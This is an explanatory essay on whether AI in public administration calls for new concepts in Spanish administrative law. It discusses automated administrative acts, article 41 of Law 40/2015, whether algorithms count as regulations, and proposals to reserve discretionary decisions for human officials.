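# Does artificial intelligence require new concepts in administrative law? Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez's 2019 article and his later answers

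## The article's question and the legal concepts it tests

Administrative law governs what public authorities may do, how they must do it, and what people can do when an authority gets it wrong. In Spain, as in much of continental Europe and Latin America, it relies on a few general concepts that apply to parking fines and motorway concessions alike. Lawyers built these concepts around human officials who read a file, make a decision and sign it. Public authorities now use software for part of that work, and some of that software uses artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do things we would call intelligent if a person did them.

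In January 2019, Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez, professor of administrative law at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, published *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en el derecho administrativo* in issue 50 of the *Revista General de Derecho Administrativo*, a Spanish law journal. He asked whether the existing concepts were still enough, and subtitled the article "new concepts for new technical realities?" The issue's special section on algorithms, AI and big data also included Juli Ponce's proposal that the law reserve certain public decisions for people.

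No open copy of the article is readily available, so this account of Cerrillo's thinking relies on three later texts: Cerrillo i Martínez's *Retos del uso de la inteligencia artificial en las administraciones públicas* (2020), a teaching text; Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico's *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada* (2025), a draft amendment to Spanish law; and Cerrillo Martínez's *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (2026), a textbook chapter. They are good evidence of his later views but weaker evidence of what he concluded in 2019. Capdeferro Villagrasa gives one direct indication of the article's content in *La inteligencia artificial del sector público* (2020), where he cites it among the works that treat AI's effect on transparency separately from its effect on the duty to give reasons.

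In spring 2019, three months after the article came out, Cerrillo took part in a seminar on the same subject in Toledo. Cotino and Valero (2019), in *Conclusions from the I International Seminar on Administrative Law and Artificial Intelligence*, name him among the scholars who worked on the final text. In the Spanish original, Cotino Hueso and Valero Torrijos's *Conclusiones del I Seminario Internacional Derecho Administrativo e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), the group called for structural changes in concepts. It wanted lawyers to settle the legal nature of algorithmic systems, possibly even as a source of law, and to reconsider whether the theories of the administrative act and of the administrative organ (the office through which an authority acts) still hold. But in its list of future work, the group ranked the legal nature of algorithms below the more practical job of setting up a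 proper administrative procedure with adequate safeguards. Because the text is collective, it doesn't establish what Cerrillo himself thought.

### Four concepts and the person behind each

An administrative act is a formal decision by a public authority that has legal effects and that the person affected can challenge. When a town council grants a bar a licence to put tables on the pavement, the licence is an administrative act. It makes the tables lawful, and a neighbour who objects can appeal against it.

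*Voluntad y motivación en actos administrativos automatizados con inteligencia artificial* (Díaz Díez, 2024) draws mainly on Colombian law, where courts and scholars usually define an administrative act as a unilateral expression of will, issued in the exercise of an administrative function and meant to produce legal effects. Scholars dispute much of this definition, including whether two parties can make an act together and whether regulations count as acts, but Díaz Díez finds that they all agree that a human being produces the act.

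An authority performs each act under a power that the law has given it. A rule-bound power (*potestad reglada*) is one whose outcome the law fixes once the authority has established the facts. If the law grants an electricity discount to households below a certain income, the official must give it to every household below that income. A discretionary power lets the authority choose between several lawful outcomes. A council with money for one new playground and three neighbourhoods that want it may choose any of them, within limits. Both kinds of power presuppose a person, who checks the facts when the power is rule-bound, and who weighs the options and can answer for the choice when it is discretionary.

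A statement of reasons (*motivación*) sets out the facts and legal grounds that an authority must give for certain decisions. For example, a family refused a school-meals grant may receive a short letter stating its income, the income ceiling and the provision that sets the ceiling. The concept rests on the assumption that somebody had these reasons before writing them down and based the decision on them.

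Public liability (*responsabilidad patrimonial*) is the duty of a public authority to compensate people for harm that its activity causes. If a cyclist breaks a wrist in a pothole that the council had left open for months, for example, the council pays. Of the four concepts, this one depends least on an identifiable person, since the cyclist can claim against the council without finding out which employee was at fault. It does need a rule of attribution, which treats the acts of an office-holder or a system as the authority's own. In practice, though, the parties often still argue in court about who knew of the pothole and for how long. AI complicates that argument because, as Capdeferro Villagrasa points out, harm can follow both when an official obeys an algorithm's result and when an official ignores it.

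Díaz Díez calls legal terms such as will and reasons "human concepts", meaning that they were devised with human beings in mind. In the theory he describes, will affects whether an administrative act exists, and reasons affect whether it is valid. A court can review an act that is defective because its reasons are bad, but if will is missing, there may be no act to review.

He also notes that lawyers have long applied these words to bodies that have no mind, such as companies and even consortia without legal personality. That history can be read as showing that the concepts are flexible, but also that they have so far relied on lawyers' understanding that actual people stood behind the company. A fully automated decision raises the question of whether people who acted much earlier, when the system was designed, are close enough to the decision for the concepts to apply.

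### Written rules and learned patterns

Software can reach an administrative decision in two quite different ways. In a rule-based system for rent subsidies, for example, a programmer writes the legal conditions into code (income below the ceiling, a registered tenancy, no other housing aid), and the program checks every applicant against them. Early AI often worked this way. In the "expert systems" that Cerrillo i Martínez describes in the teaching text, programmers coded the rules and criteria that human experts had identified.

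In machine learning, a system is built by finding patterns in data, so people do not write its decision rules one by one. The developer supplies thousands of old subsidy files, marked to show which turned out to be fraudulent. The algorithm searches them for correlations and builds a model. The developer tests the model statistically and improves it, and the authority then runs it on new applicants. Such a model might give a high fraud score to people who moved house twice in a year and applied late at night, although no statute mentions either fact and no programmer chose them. With deep learning, which uses large networks loosely modelled on the brain, even the people who operate the system cannot easily find out why it produced a given result, which is why it is usually called a "black box".

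The legal concepts are harder to apply to a fraud score than to written rules. When a program applies written rules, a judge can compare the code with the statute to see whether the income ceilings match. If they do not, somebody typed the wrong number. The programmed rule can also more or less serve as the statement of reasons. A fraud score has no such rule to check against the statute. The official can report the score, but a correlation between late-night applications and past fraud is not a legal ground for refusing a subsidy, and nobody at the authority ever decided that it should be. Error is also harder to define, because a model that performs well on average will be wrong about some people even when nothing has malfunctioned.

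Capdeferro Villagrasa draws the same contrast for transparency. An authority may only need to publish the requirements that the programmers used if the algorithm is simple, but that is not enough for a system that identifies and weighs patterns no human told it to look for. In the textbook chapter, Cerrillo Martínez adds that a learning system may change as it takes in new data, which makes it harder for people to form a reasonable expectation of what the authority will decide. Different models could in principle assess two identical applications if one were submitted in March and the other in October.

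Secrecy can make the simplest program as opaque as a neural network, so the argument should not rest entirely on this distinction. The teaching text by Cerrillo i Martínez gives several causes of opacity, and only some of them are technical. Contractors want to protect trade secrets, and authorities fear that people who know how a system works will find ways round it. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, detected errors in the program that decides who qualifies for the electricity discount. It did so without the source code, which the government and the national transparency council both refused to release, as Capdeferro Villagrasa recounts. The program applies conditions laid down in law, and its opacity came from secrecy rather than machine learning. The Supreme Court took up the matter in 2025 and, as Cerrillo Martínez reports, recognised a principle of "algorithmic transparency".

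Little information exists on what Spanish authorities have automated, but Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico conclude that the automation usually relies on rules rather than machine learning. Most of it handles simple tasks of little legal significance, such as issuing receipts for documents or checking the data in an application. The hardest version of the 2019 question therefore concerns a minority of systems, at least among those that act with no official involved.

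Prediction also suits some legal concepts better than others. Huergo Lora, in *Inteligencia artificial y administraciones públicas*, separates software that automates rule-bound activity from AI that works by prediction, and he sees a use for the second in giving content to legal concepts about probability. If a statute requires inspectors to visit the premises where the risk of fire is greatest, a statistical estimate of risk is close to what they need. But an estimate, however accurate, is the wrong basis for deciding who receives a subsidy that a statute grants to everyone below an income ceiling.

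### The typewriter order and the options for regulation

How should the law respond? In the teaching text Cerrillo i Martínez borrows his list of options from earlier arguments about regulating the internet. Lawmakers can apply existing law to each new use of AI as it arrives. They can adapt existing law where it fits badly, or pass new rules made for the purpose. States can agree international rules that set a common minimum. Or developers can regulate themselves, through codes of conduct that they write and promise to keep, an option he thinks may be particularly useful because private companies lead the field and often know far more about their systems than any regulator does. (The same fact is a reason for caution, since the party that knows most is also the one with most to gain from gentle rules.)

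He adds other tools to the list. The design of a program is already a form of regulation, because code determines in advance what the system will and will not do. The precautionary principle would let authorities limit or refuse an innovation until someone shows that it will not cause harm. He turns to ethics where law reaches its limits, for questions such as which activities people should keep for themselves.

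All of these options concern rules. A parliament could adopt any of them without changing the concept of an administrative act, and Spanish lawmakers have mostly handled earlier technologies this way. In the textbook chapter, Cerrillo Martínez cites a royal order of 12 February 1900 that told state, provincial and municipal offices to accept typewritten applications and documents on the same terms, and with the same effects, as handwritten ones. A law of 1992 allowed authorities to use electronic means, a law of 2007 made much of this mandatory, and a law of 2015 made electronic processing the ordinary way of handling a case. Each time, the rules changed after the technology did, and lawmakers did not need to create a new kind of decision.

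The comparison holds for much of what authorities now do with computers. An electronic receipt, for example, is a paper receipt in another medium. A program that applies fixed conditions is a harder case, but an official could repeat every step by hand and get the same result.

It holds less well for machine learning. The order of 1900 concerned papers that people handed in at the counter, so it changed how information reached the office but not who decided what to do with it. Unlike a typewriter, which adds nothing to the content of a letter, a model that scores applicants for fraud adds a judgement about them that no official had made before. Cerrillo uses the order only to show that the law has met new technology before. In the same chapter, he describes AI and other recent technologies as the basis of a new model of administration, which Spanish law does not yet adequately reflect. Elsewhere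 he denies that digital administration is just another stage in the adoption of electronic means. Still, when he explains in 2026 how the law will absorb the new model, he expects this to happen gradually, through new rules, and does not mention new concepts.

### When a concept has failed

Lawyers have worked with strained concepts for centuries. A strained concept still works if people who receive an official decision can use it to find out who decided, whether the decision was lawful, and what remedy follows. The concepts behind the pavement licence pass this test easily, because a named office granted the licence, a judge can compare it with the local by-law, and the neighbour can appeal. A concept may also pass only in part. For example, the law might name an office responsible for every decision a learned model produces, which settles who decided, while a judge still has no way to tell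 whether a particular refusal was lawful.

Where a concept falls short, lawmakers can keep it as it stands, amend the rules around it, or replace it. The proposal by Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico is a clear example of amendment. Spanish law defines automated administrative action as an act or step in a procedure carried out wholly by electronic means, with no public employee directly involved. They would keep that definition and add a few words to specify that the electronic means may be based on rules, AI systems or both. They do not think the current text forbids AI, since it doesn't specify what electronic means are or how much autonomy they may have, but the addition would make it certain that AI is allowed. They would also require the authority, before it starts using a system, to give a reasoned assessment of how far the system automates the decision and how it affects people's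 rights.

Replacing the concept of the administrative act would be a deeper change. Díaz Díez starts from two hypotheses about automated acts. The first is that nothing has changed, because the authority designed or ordered the system and the will and reasons behind the act are still those of the competent office. The second is that the will and reasons now belong to the algorithm. A legal system that adopted the second view would be using the old name for a new concept. It would have to work out the legal consequences again, because appeals, time limits and the courts' power to annul all depend on the administrative act as lawyers now understand it. Anyone who wants to replace the concept has to explain what the person who was refused the subsidy would appeal against instead.

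## Administrative acts produced without a human decision-maker

Those who doubt that a computer can issue an administrative act argue that such an act expresses a will, and that only human beings have a will. On this view, if a program refuses a subsidy and no official looks at the file, the refusal is not an administrative act, because no human being willed it.

Whether a program's output is an administrative act matters because people appeal against acts. Power companies run BOSCO, the electricity-discount program in which Civio detected errors. The rules on the discount direct anyone who disagrees with the result to the consumer complaints service, not to the ministry. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, thinks this arrangement only makes sense if the government did not regard the program's output as a real decision. In December 2021, however, a Spanish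 administrative court treated the output as an administrative act of the ministry that could be challenged before the ministry and in court. An appeal court upheld that judgment in 2024, before the case reached the Supreme Court.

### Whose will an act expresses

The premise that an administrative act expresses a will is old. Díaz Díez recalls that Colombia's 1984 code defined administrative acts as conduct or omissions on which will or intelligence had a direct and immediate influence. It would be hard to show that either had an immediate influence on a fully automated refusal. Lawmakers repealed the definition in 1989.

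Many Spanish textbooks follow a broader definition from the Italian jurist Guido Zanobini, under which an act may declare a will, a judgement, knowledge or a desire. A certificate of residence declares knowledge, and nobody has to want anything for it to be valid. Tahirí Moreno uses this definition to classify the outputs of algorithms as acts. The objection remains, though, because lawyers have understood all four words as referring to human reasoning. Anyone who denies that a machine can will something will probably also deny that it can judge or know something.

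It is more useful to ask whose will an administrative act requires. One school, influential in Italy, locates that will in the official's mind. Some Spanish scholars instead find an objective will in the legal rule that grants the power, so the official's state of mind matters little. Administrative silence supports the second view. When an authority fails to answer an application in time, the law may treat the silence as a grant or a refusal. The applicant then has an act to rely on or challenge, even if no official read the application. Díaz Díez reports that lawyers find the human will here in the people who wrote the rule on silence. If that is enough when no official has read the application, it should also be enough when a program applies an income ceiling.

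The usual reply to the objection is based on attribution. The law gives a power to an office, not to the official who works there, so when she signs a refusal, it counts as the office's refusal. Lawyers call this the theory of the organ. A parliament can attribute a decision to an office on the basis of something other than an official's signature, and Spain's has done so. There, an authority that automates a decision signs it with an electronic seal or a verification code linked to the authority. Cerrillo Martínez explains that security measures of this kind should guarantee which office the decision belongs to, that it reflects the authority's will, and that nobody has altered it. "Will" in this context has more to do with authenticity than with psychology.

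In the best-known Spanish statement of this difficulty, Isaac Martín Delgado wrote in 2009 that the total absence of a natural person from the making of a decision does not seem to fit the theory of the organ or the concept of the administrative act. The textbook chapter by Cerrillo Martínez quotes only this passage, which makes Martín Delgado look like an opponent of automated acts. But he thought lawyers could resolve the difficulty. The 2025 proposal by Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico also quotes a sentence from the same article in which he calls automated action perfectly compatible with both the theory and the concept.

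### What article 41 requires

Spanish lawmakers legislated on automated administrative action while theorists still disagreed about it. A 2003 tax statute dealt with it, a 2007 law regulated it for central government, and article 41 of Law 40/2015 extended the rules to public authorities generally.

The definition of "automated administrative action" requires wholly electronic means, an administrative procedure and no direct intervention by a public employee. The procedure requirement excludes, for example, driverless city buses and software that picks out taxpayers for inspection before any procedure has begun.

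Before it starts, the authority must name the office or offices in charge of:

- the specifications
- programming
- maintenance
- supervision and quality control
- where appropriate, an audit of the information system and its source code

The authority must also name the office that counts as responsible if somebody challenges the result. In central government, the head of the competent office has also had to authorise the automation in a formal resolution since 2021. The resolution must be published on the authority's official website and set out the available appeals, where to lodge them and the deadlines. Someone refused by an automated decision can therefore find out whom to appeal to.

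Cerrillo Martínez wrote in 2026 that, of the three elements, the absence of human intervention used to raise the most doubts, but that lawyers now widely accept it in view of the statute. This is believable as a report of legal opinion but weaker as an answer to the objection, because a statute can make a program's output valid without showing that anybody chose its content. With fixed programs this hardly matters, since somebody did choose the content. Italy's Council of State used this point in 2019 when it accepted the automatic sorting of large numbers of applications under preset rules, stressing that human beings had drawn up the rules. An administrative court in Lazio was much stricter the same year, holding that no program, however perfect, could wholly replace an official's inquiry and judgement.

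Article 41 was written with fixed programs in mind, but its wording also covers machine learning, as Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico argue. The list of offices that the authority must name fits machine learning less well. The rules of a learned model, so far as there are any, are in its numerical weights and not in the source code, so an auditor could read every line of the code and still not know why late applications get a bad score. Article 41 also does not require the authority to name anyone who is responsible for the training data or decides when to retrain the model.

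The government partly filled this gap by regulation in 2021. Each authority must list its automated actions on its official website and describe, among other things, the data used to configure and train them. The regulation gives the public some information but still does not make any office responsible for the data.

### A fine, a signed refusal and an unsigned one

Speeding fines are the easiest case. Cameras record the offence, and a national centre set up in 2007 processes the reports automatically. Cerrillo Martínez says it has processed more than twenty million, all from regions where central government still handles traffic. Even if no official took part at any stage, including issuing the fine, the objection about will would have little force, because the law fixes the limit and the penalty, and any official with the same camera reading would have to reach the same result. Article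 41 would apply in full, and a driver who thought the camera was faulty would know which office to write to.

Suppose that an official in a benefits office sees a fraud score of 87 out of 100, refuses the application and signs the letter. This raises no problem under traditional theory, since a competent human being made the decision, at least formally. But because she intervened directly, article 41 no longer applies, and the authority does not have to name an office to supervise or audit the model. Oddly, the law therefore requires a full list of responsible offices for the speed camera, which is fairly easy to check, but not for the fraud model.

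According to Cerrillo Martínez, public authorities most often use AI to support a person who then decides. When somebody asked the Spanish tax agency for information about its software, the agency argued that a similar provision in tax law covered only programs that exercise a public power directly, not those that merely support its staff.

EU data-protection law goes further, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held (case C-634/21) that the score is itself a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. A narrower reading would have let companies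 get round Article 22 and left a gap in people's protection. Tahirí Moreno takes the judgment to cover any step that is preparatory in form but decisive in substance. Where the law allows a solely automated decision, the person affected should be able to obtain human intervention, give their view, receive an explanation and challenge the result.

On this reading, the score of 87 is probably a decision in its own right if the official routinely follows such scores. This is an inference, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a benefits office may well run its own model. It also depends on how often the official overrides high scores, which somebody has to find out. The authority has a decent defence if she overrode a third of them last year, but not if she overrode none out of four thousand. Even where article 22 applies, it protects only natural persons, so a small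 company refused a grant gets nothing from it. The judgment also does not turn the score into an administrative act with its own appeal.

If the model refuses the application by itself, article 41 applies again. The applicant knows which office is responsible, and attribution works as well as it did for the speeding fine. But it is unclear what anyone willed, beyond having a model that would find fraud. The comparison with silence fails here because the people who wrote the rule on silence knew what the rule was, even though they did not know the individual cases. Those who commission a learned model know neither the cases nor the rule that the model will in effect apply.

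Whether attribution is enough depends on the purpose of the requirement of will. If the requirement only serves to identify the responsible authority, attribution is sufficient and lawyers can stop referring to will. But it may also serve to guarantee that somebody with legal power chose the ground on which the authority refuses people. If so, a narrower form of the objection still applies despite article 41, because nobody chose the ground here and naming a responsible office does not change that.

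### Whether an algorithm is itself a regulation

One way to bring back a human choice is to control how the authority adopts the system. Andrés Boix argued in 2020 that the algorithms public authorities use to make decisions are regulations, meaning general legal rules made by the executive. The authority would then have to publish them like other legal rules and adopt them through the procedure for making regulations, which in Spain normally includes public consultation and official reports. People could challenge the algorithm itself, through the same routes as a regulation, as well as the decision it produced in their case.

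Alejandro Huergo replied the same year that "algorithms are algorithms and regulations are regulations". In his view, algorithms serve several purposes, such as assisting the authority, supplementing legal rules or making decisions more objective. If he is right, the authority can use an algorithm without the consultation and official publication that regulations require. It must still comply with the rules on automated action where they apply, and a person who objects challenges the decision itself.

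Cerrillo Martínez thinks there is probably no single answer, because algorithms differ in design, purpose and capacity to innovate. Capacity to innovate is the most useful of these criteria, since Spanish lawyers commonly distinguish a regulation, which adds something to the legal order, from an act, which applies what is already there. A program that compares a car's speed with the legal limit adds nothing, but one that ranks nursery applications and gives points for something no by-law mentions adds a criterion that residents might well want to argue about. Boix's argument is strong in the nursery example, and the authority could publish the points table without much trouble.

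The fraud model adds even more, because it may refuse people on grounds that appear in no law. Yet it is the hardest to treat as a regulation, because a residents' association could do little with several million numerical weights and each retraining would amount to an amendment. Cerrillo does not sort the cases this way. "No single answer" is probably true, but without some such test it does not help an authority choose a procedure. He insists that authorities must respect the general principles of automated administration, including transparency and equality, however the system is classified.

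Tahirí Moreno sides with Huergo and goes further. He argues that algorithms cannot be a source of legal rules, and that a statute giving them this status would be unconstitutional because it would replace law with mathematical criteria. He would rather require authorities to use only "white box" systems, which let people follow how they reach a result. His argument against treating algorithms as a source of law does not fully address Boix's proposal to place them under the safeguards that apply to regulations, because a regulation is subordinate to statute and courts can annul it. Vicente Álvarez García has instead suggested that algorithms have the same nature as technical standards.

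### What the proposals would change

Díaz Díez wants to keep will as a human concept. In his 2024 article he finds it mainly in the programming of the system and then in its supervision once it is running, so no official has to will each refusal. This is difficult when an outside company writes the program, because the company has no legal power to issue acts. He answers that the competent office must approve the automation beforehand, and that the programmers must stay in dialogue with officials so that the design is what the office wants. Supervisors must then check whether the patterns the system has learned still match the authority's will, and correct the system if they don't.

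He presents this as preserving the concept, but it also changes the concept by attaching the authority's will to a system that will decide about thousands of people, instead of to a decision about one person. The change is small for rule-bound powers, and he recognises that his account explains these better than discretionary ones. For a learned model, whether its decisions express the authority's will depends entirely on supervision, and nobody can compare the model's pattern with that will unless they can find out what the pattern is. He thinks authorities should avoid black boxes, mainly because of the duty to give reasons.

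Tahirí Moreno keeps the concept of the administrative act but replaces a related category with "algorithmic administrative action", which covers any output that influences, guides or supports what an authority does, whether or not the system uses AI. He would amend article 41 so that it also applies outside a formal procedure, and so that an official who merely validates a result with her signature no longer counts as having intervened. The signed refusal would then come under article 41.

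What follows depends on where the output comes in:

- An output that ends a procedure is a decision, with the usual appeals.
- Any other output within a procedure is a preparatory act, which the authority must include in the final decision.
- An output produced before any procedure begins goes into the file if a procedure follows that could harm the person.

HERMES, a program that tax inspectors use to profile taxpayers by their risk of fraud, belongs to the last group. A taxpayer it selected would be able to learn what data it used, how it reached its result and how far that result influenced the inspection. But at present, a 2007 tax regulation keeps the selection systems confidential.

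Huergo has objected to this line of thought, arguing that inspecting someone is not punishing them and that the law should not demand more of software than of an official doing the same thing. Tahirí Moreno answers that people can examine a program's data and logic but could never examine an official's hunch. This answer is good for programs people can understand but weaker for black boxes. He also excludes purely auxiliary tasks from his category without giving a clear test for distinguishing them from tasks that guide an office's work. A spreadsheet that sorts files by date, for example, also guides that work.

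The draft by Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico changes only the rules. In their companion paper, *Fundamentos normativos y competenciales de la propuesta normativa* (2025), they point out that the Constitution leaves the procedure for producing administrative acts to statute, and infer that legislation should settle what part AI may play in it. The draft's new article 41 has four paragraphs.

The first paragraph keeps the current definition and adds the reference to rules and AI systems. The second requires the reasoned assessment before the system starts operating. That assessment must also cover the general principles of Law 40/2015 and the national security and interoperability standards. The authority would have to publish a description of how the system is designed and works, and of the arrangements for transparency, supervision, control and accountability. This publication duty suits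 machine learning better than a list built around source code.

The third paragraph would allow authorities to make automated decisions with legal effects using personal data, provided they guarantee people's rights under data-protection law. It is evidently meant to supply the legal authorisation that article 22 requires. But under article 22 the authorising law is supposed to lay down suitable safeguards of its own, and this paragraph mostly refers back to data-protection law for them. The last paragraph would let each authority set up a panel to hear complaints about automated action. People could complain to the panel instead of making the ordinary administrative appeal before going to court.

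The draft also drops article 41's current requirement that the authority name an office for each task and one to answer challenges. It provides for supervision and accountability arrangements but does not say who must run them. Other rules would still identify the competent office in many cases, but this requirement is the part of article 41 that does most to answer the objection about will, and it would be easy to restore.

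The draft also keeps the condition that no public employee has intervened directly, so a decision would still fall outside article 41 if an official signed whatever the model recommended. In the same paper, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico end their discussion of Austria by concluding that partly automated decisions cause the greatest problems.

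## Discretionary decisions and the limits on automating them

The lack of a human choice is a weak objection to automated speeding fines, but it might be a strong one when an agency decides which research project to fund, because several answers may be lawful. Several Spanish regions have treated it as a strong objection by legislating limits on the automation of discretionary decisions, and Juli Ponce, professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, has argued for such limits since 2019.

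### What counts as discretion

Spanish lawyers traditionally describe discretion as a free choice between legally equivalent options. Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, objects to the word "free". He defines discretion as a choice between alternatives on non-legal grounds, such as political, economic or aesthetic ones, and says the authority must take care over that choice. He derives this duty from the right to good administration. Officials must gather the information they need, give each relevant factor its proper weight and ignore irrelevant ones.

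An authority has discretion in the narrow sense when it can lawfully do more than one thing even after everyone agrees on the facts and on the meaning of the words. Interpreting a vague legal term is different. If a statute promises help to people in "unfit" housing, officials may disagree about whether a damp flat is unfit, but the outcome follows once they settle that. Technical assessment is also different, because an engineer who judges whether a wall is about to collapse is applying expertise to a question of fact, even if another competent engineer would use a different method and disagree.

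Ponce's definition is wider, and includes technical assessments that leave a margin of judgement and vague terms that call for a value judgement. He wants the law to reserve discretionary decisions for people, so his limit might cover the wall even though the engineer isn't choosing between policies. There is good reason to keep the categories apart, because an estimate that the wall will stand can turn out to be wrong in a way that a council's choice between two playgrounds can't. Italian courts already treat them differently. The Italian administrative lawyer Gianluca Gardini explains in *De la administración analógica a la administración por algoritmos* that judges there now look for the most reliable technical answer, which they would not do for a pure choice.

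### A grant for innovative quality

Suppose a regional agency has one €30,000 grant left, and the law requires it to fund a project of "innovative quality". Two eligible applicants remain. A beekeeper has designed a sensor that detects illness in a hive from its sound, and a small shipyard has designed a battery for fishing boats.

In one version, the agency uses a fixed formula. Each project gets marks out of ten for novelty, feasibility and benefit to the region, weighted at 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The beekeeper scores 9, 5 and 4, for a total of 6.4. The shipyard scores 6, 8 and 7, for a total of 7.0, and wins. If the weights were 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the beekeeper would win by 7.2 to 6.6. Both sets of weights could be lawful, so whoever approves them makes much of the choice months before anyone applies.

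The rest of the choice is made in awarding the marks. If a panel awards them, people are still judging each project. If a program measures novelty by counting patents, the official who chose that measure has done the judging, and a beekeeper who can't afford a patent lawyer loses without anyone having considered such applicants.

In another version, the agency trains a model on 2,000 past applications, each labelled "funded" or "refused". The model gives the shipyard 0.81 and the beekeeper 0.34, perhaps because past winners tended to have industrial premises and a university partner. Nobody chose that pattern, which emerged from separate decisions by past panels. The developer, however, chose what the model should predict. If she had labelled the old files by whether each project was still running five years later, the ranking might have been different, and so would the meaning of "innovative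 quality". The head of the agency then chose to use the model, possibly without knowing that the developer had made this choice.

A new government that preferred rural projects could change the formula quickly. Retraining the model would be harder, since the data may include few rural winners. Gardini calls such algorithms "conservative" because they work on the assumption that the future will be like the past. This is a problem for any discretionary power, especially for a grant that is supposed to reward novelty.

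By 2026 the agency could also give a large language model both applications and a page setting out its priorities, and ask for a ranking with reasons. Whoever wrote the page would then make part of the choice. The rest would depend on how the model applies the word "innovative", which results from its training by a company with no legal power to award grants.

### Ponce's reservation for humans

As Cerrillo Martínez quotes him, Ponce proposed in 2019 that the law reserve certain decisions for humans, and recommended prohibiting the use of AI in exercising discretionary powers. Under his narrower 2024 version, a person must make the final discretionary decision, but AI may help, and parliament may allow exceptions by statute if it can justify them under the principle of good administration. He compares this reservation for humans (*reserva de humanidad*) to the existing rule that only career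 civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their protected status helps them resist outside pressure.

He has a separate objection to each kind of software. Fixed rules can lead to what English lawyers call fettering, where an authority commits itself in advance and stops looking at individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, the judges held that anyone with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. Spanish lawyers don't use this doctrine, but Ponce found a similar ruling from 2015. The Supreme Court struck down a rule on medicine prices because the government had replaced the discretion that a statute gave the authority with an automatic calculation from a single parameter.

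This objection is sound but narrow. Ponce himself cites Paul Craig's account of English law, under which an authority may apply a general policy as long as applicants can argue against its application to them. Spanish authorities also publish weighted criteria for grants when no computer is involved. So the agency could probably use its formula if an official would read a letter from the beekeeper about patents and could act on it. Eduardo Gamero, one of the opponents Ponce quotes, goes further and argues that an authority can adapt to circumstances by how it designs and sets up the system, though this works only for circumstances the designers thought of.

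Ponce objects to statistical systems on the ground that machines lack empathy, which he defines as both understanding other people's difficulties and adjusting to them, and sharing their feelings. The language models of 2025 and 2026 do well on the understanding part, at least judging by their output. They can read a rambling letter, notice that a late applicant was in hospital and suggest extending the deadline. Ponce would call this imitation, and he may be right, since nobody has shown that these systems feel anything. But the duty he relies on is to take a person's situation into account, and an official can fulfil it by reading the file carefully, without feeling anything. Ponce puts psychopaths, who lack empathy, at about one per cent of the population, and public authorities do not screen them out when hiring staff for benefits offices.

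His other premise about ability is that AI systems cannot perform abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for forming a hypothesis that would explain an observation. If the shipyard's income halved one spring, an official might guess that roadworks had cut off the harbour, and then check. Ponce holds that rule-based systems only deduce and statistical systems only generalise from data. In 2023 he expected no change in the short or medium term. Ponce Solé (2025) repeats the claim in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*.

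The premise is wrong about current AI. Language models routinely propose an explanation for a software failure, test it and try another if it doesn't fit. They learned to do this from statistical training, but how a system was trained does not settle what it can do. The premise still holds for the model that scores grants, which would produce its 0.34 without checking for roadworks. Ponce also quotes the view that abduction is impossible without empathy. If that were true, the success of language models at abduction would be evidence that they have empathy, which he presumably does not mean to imply.

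Some of his other arguments depend less on what AI is able to do. He argues that where people have a right to be heard before an unfavourable decision, the decision can't be fully automated, even if the power is rule-bound. His example is the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Under the regulation, people who are refused authorisation are given a reason and can appeal, but they get no hearing beforehand, which he considers a breach of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. He also says that authorities must be able to justify discretionary choices, which they can't do if the system is a black box.

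Ponce also takes up an argument by the scholar McCann that discretion involves a moral commitment and that officials will be tempted to hide behind a machine. Better AI strengthens this argument, because it is easier to hide behind a system that is usually right. But the temptation also exists when AI only advises, a use Ponce allows. He relies on supervision by qualified people who know about automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever the system recommends.

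Ponce adapts a formula from the American judge Learned Hand to determine how much care this supervision needs. The authority should spend at least *p* × *D*, where *p* is the probability of harm and *D* is its severity. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model wrongly costs an applicant the €30,000 grant, the agency should spend at least €600 on checking that application. To apply the formula, the agency has to estimate its error rate, which is useful. But the formula doesn't account for how many errors the checking would catch, and spending the €600 on officials' signatures alone would catch very few.

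The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, treated this as a question of delegation. In suggestions to the European Commission in 2024, quoted by Ponce, she pointed out that EU institutions may delegate clearly defined technical powers under strict review, but not a wide discretion that involves policy choices. She asked the Commission to consider whether the tasks it gives to AI are really technical. By analogy, the regional agency could let a program check that an applicant's budget adds up, but could not let it decide whether bees should take priority over boats, however capable the program became.

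Courts have so far paid more attention to control over criteria than to discretion. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria in a directive on airline passenger data ruled out self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human intervention and control. France's Constitutional Council had decided in 2018 that an individual administrative decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the body using it. Gardini reads the French ruling as excluding machine learning as the sole basis for such decisions. The passage that Ponce quotes is narrower, because a model that the agency trains once, tests and then freezes does not revise its own rules.

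### Boix and Gardini on where AI helps

Andrés Boix, who holds that algorithms used for public decisions are regulations, argued in 2020 that authorities may use AI for discretionary decisions and that it may contribute most there. Gardini takes a similar view, arguing that AI adds little to rule-bound decisions because they are already easy to program. Where the law leaves a choice, he argues, AI can find connections in large amounts of data that no official would have time to look for, and it can reduce arbitrary differences between decision-makers. He cites a study in which judges granted parole more often early in the day or after lunch than just before a break. Other researchers have disputed that finding because the order of the cases was not random, but most people who have sat on a selection panel would agree that panels vary.

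These are good arguments for giving officials better information but weaker ones for letting the system decide, since a model that treats every beekeeper alike may leave out the same relevant fact about beekeepers every time. Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, wants authorities to disclose as much as possible about learned models, including the training data, so that people can look for errors and biases.

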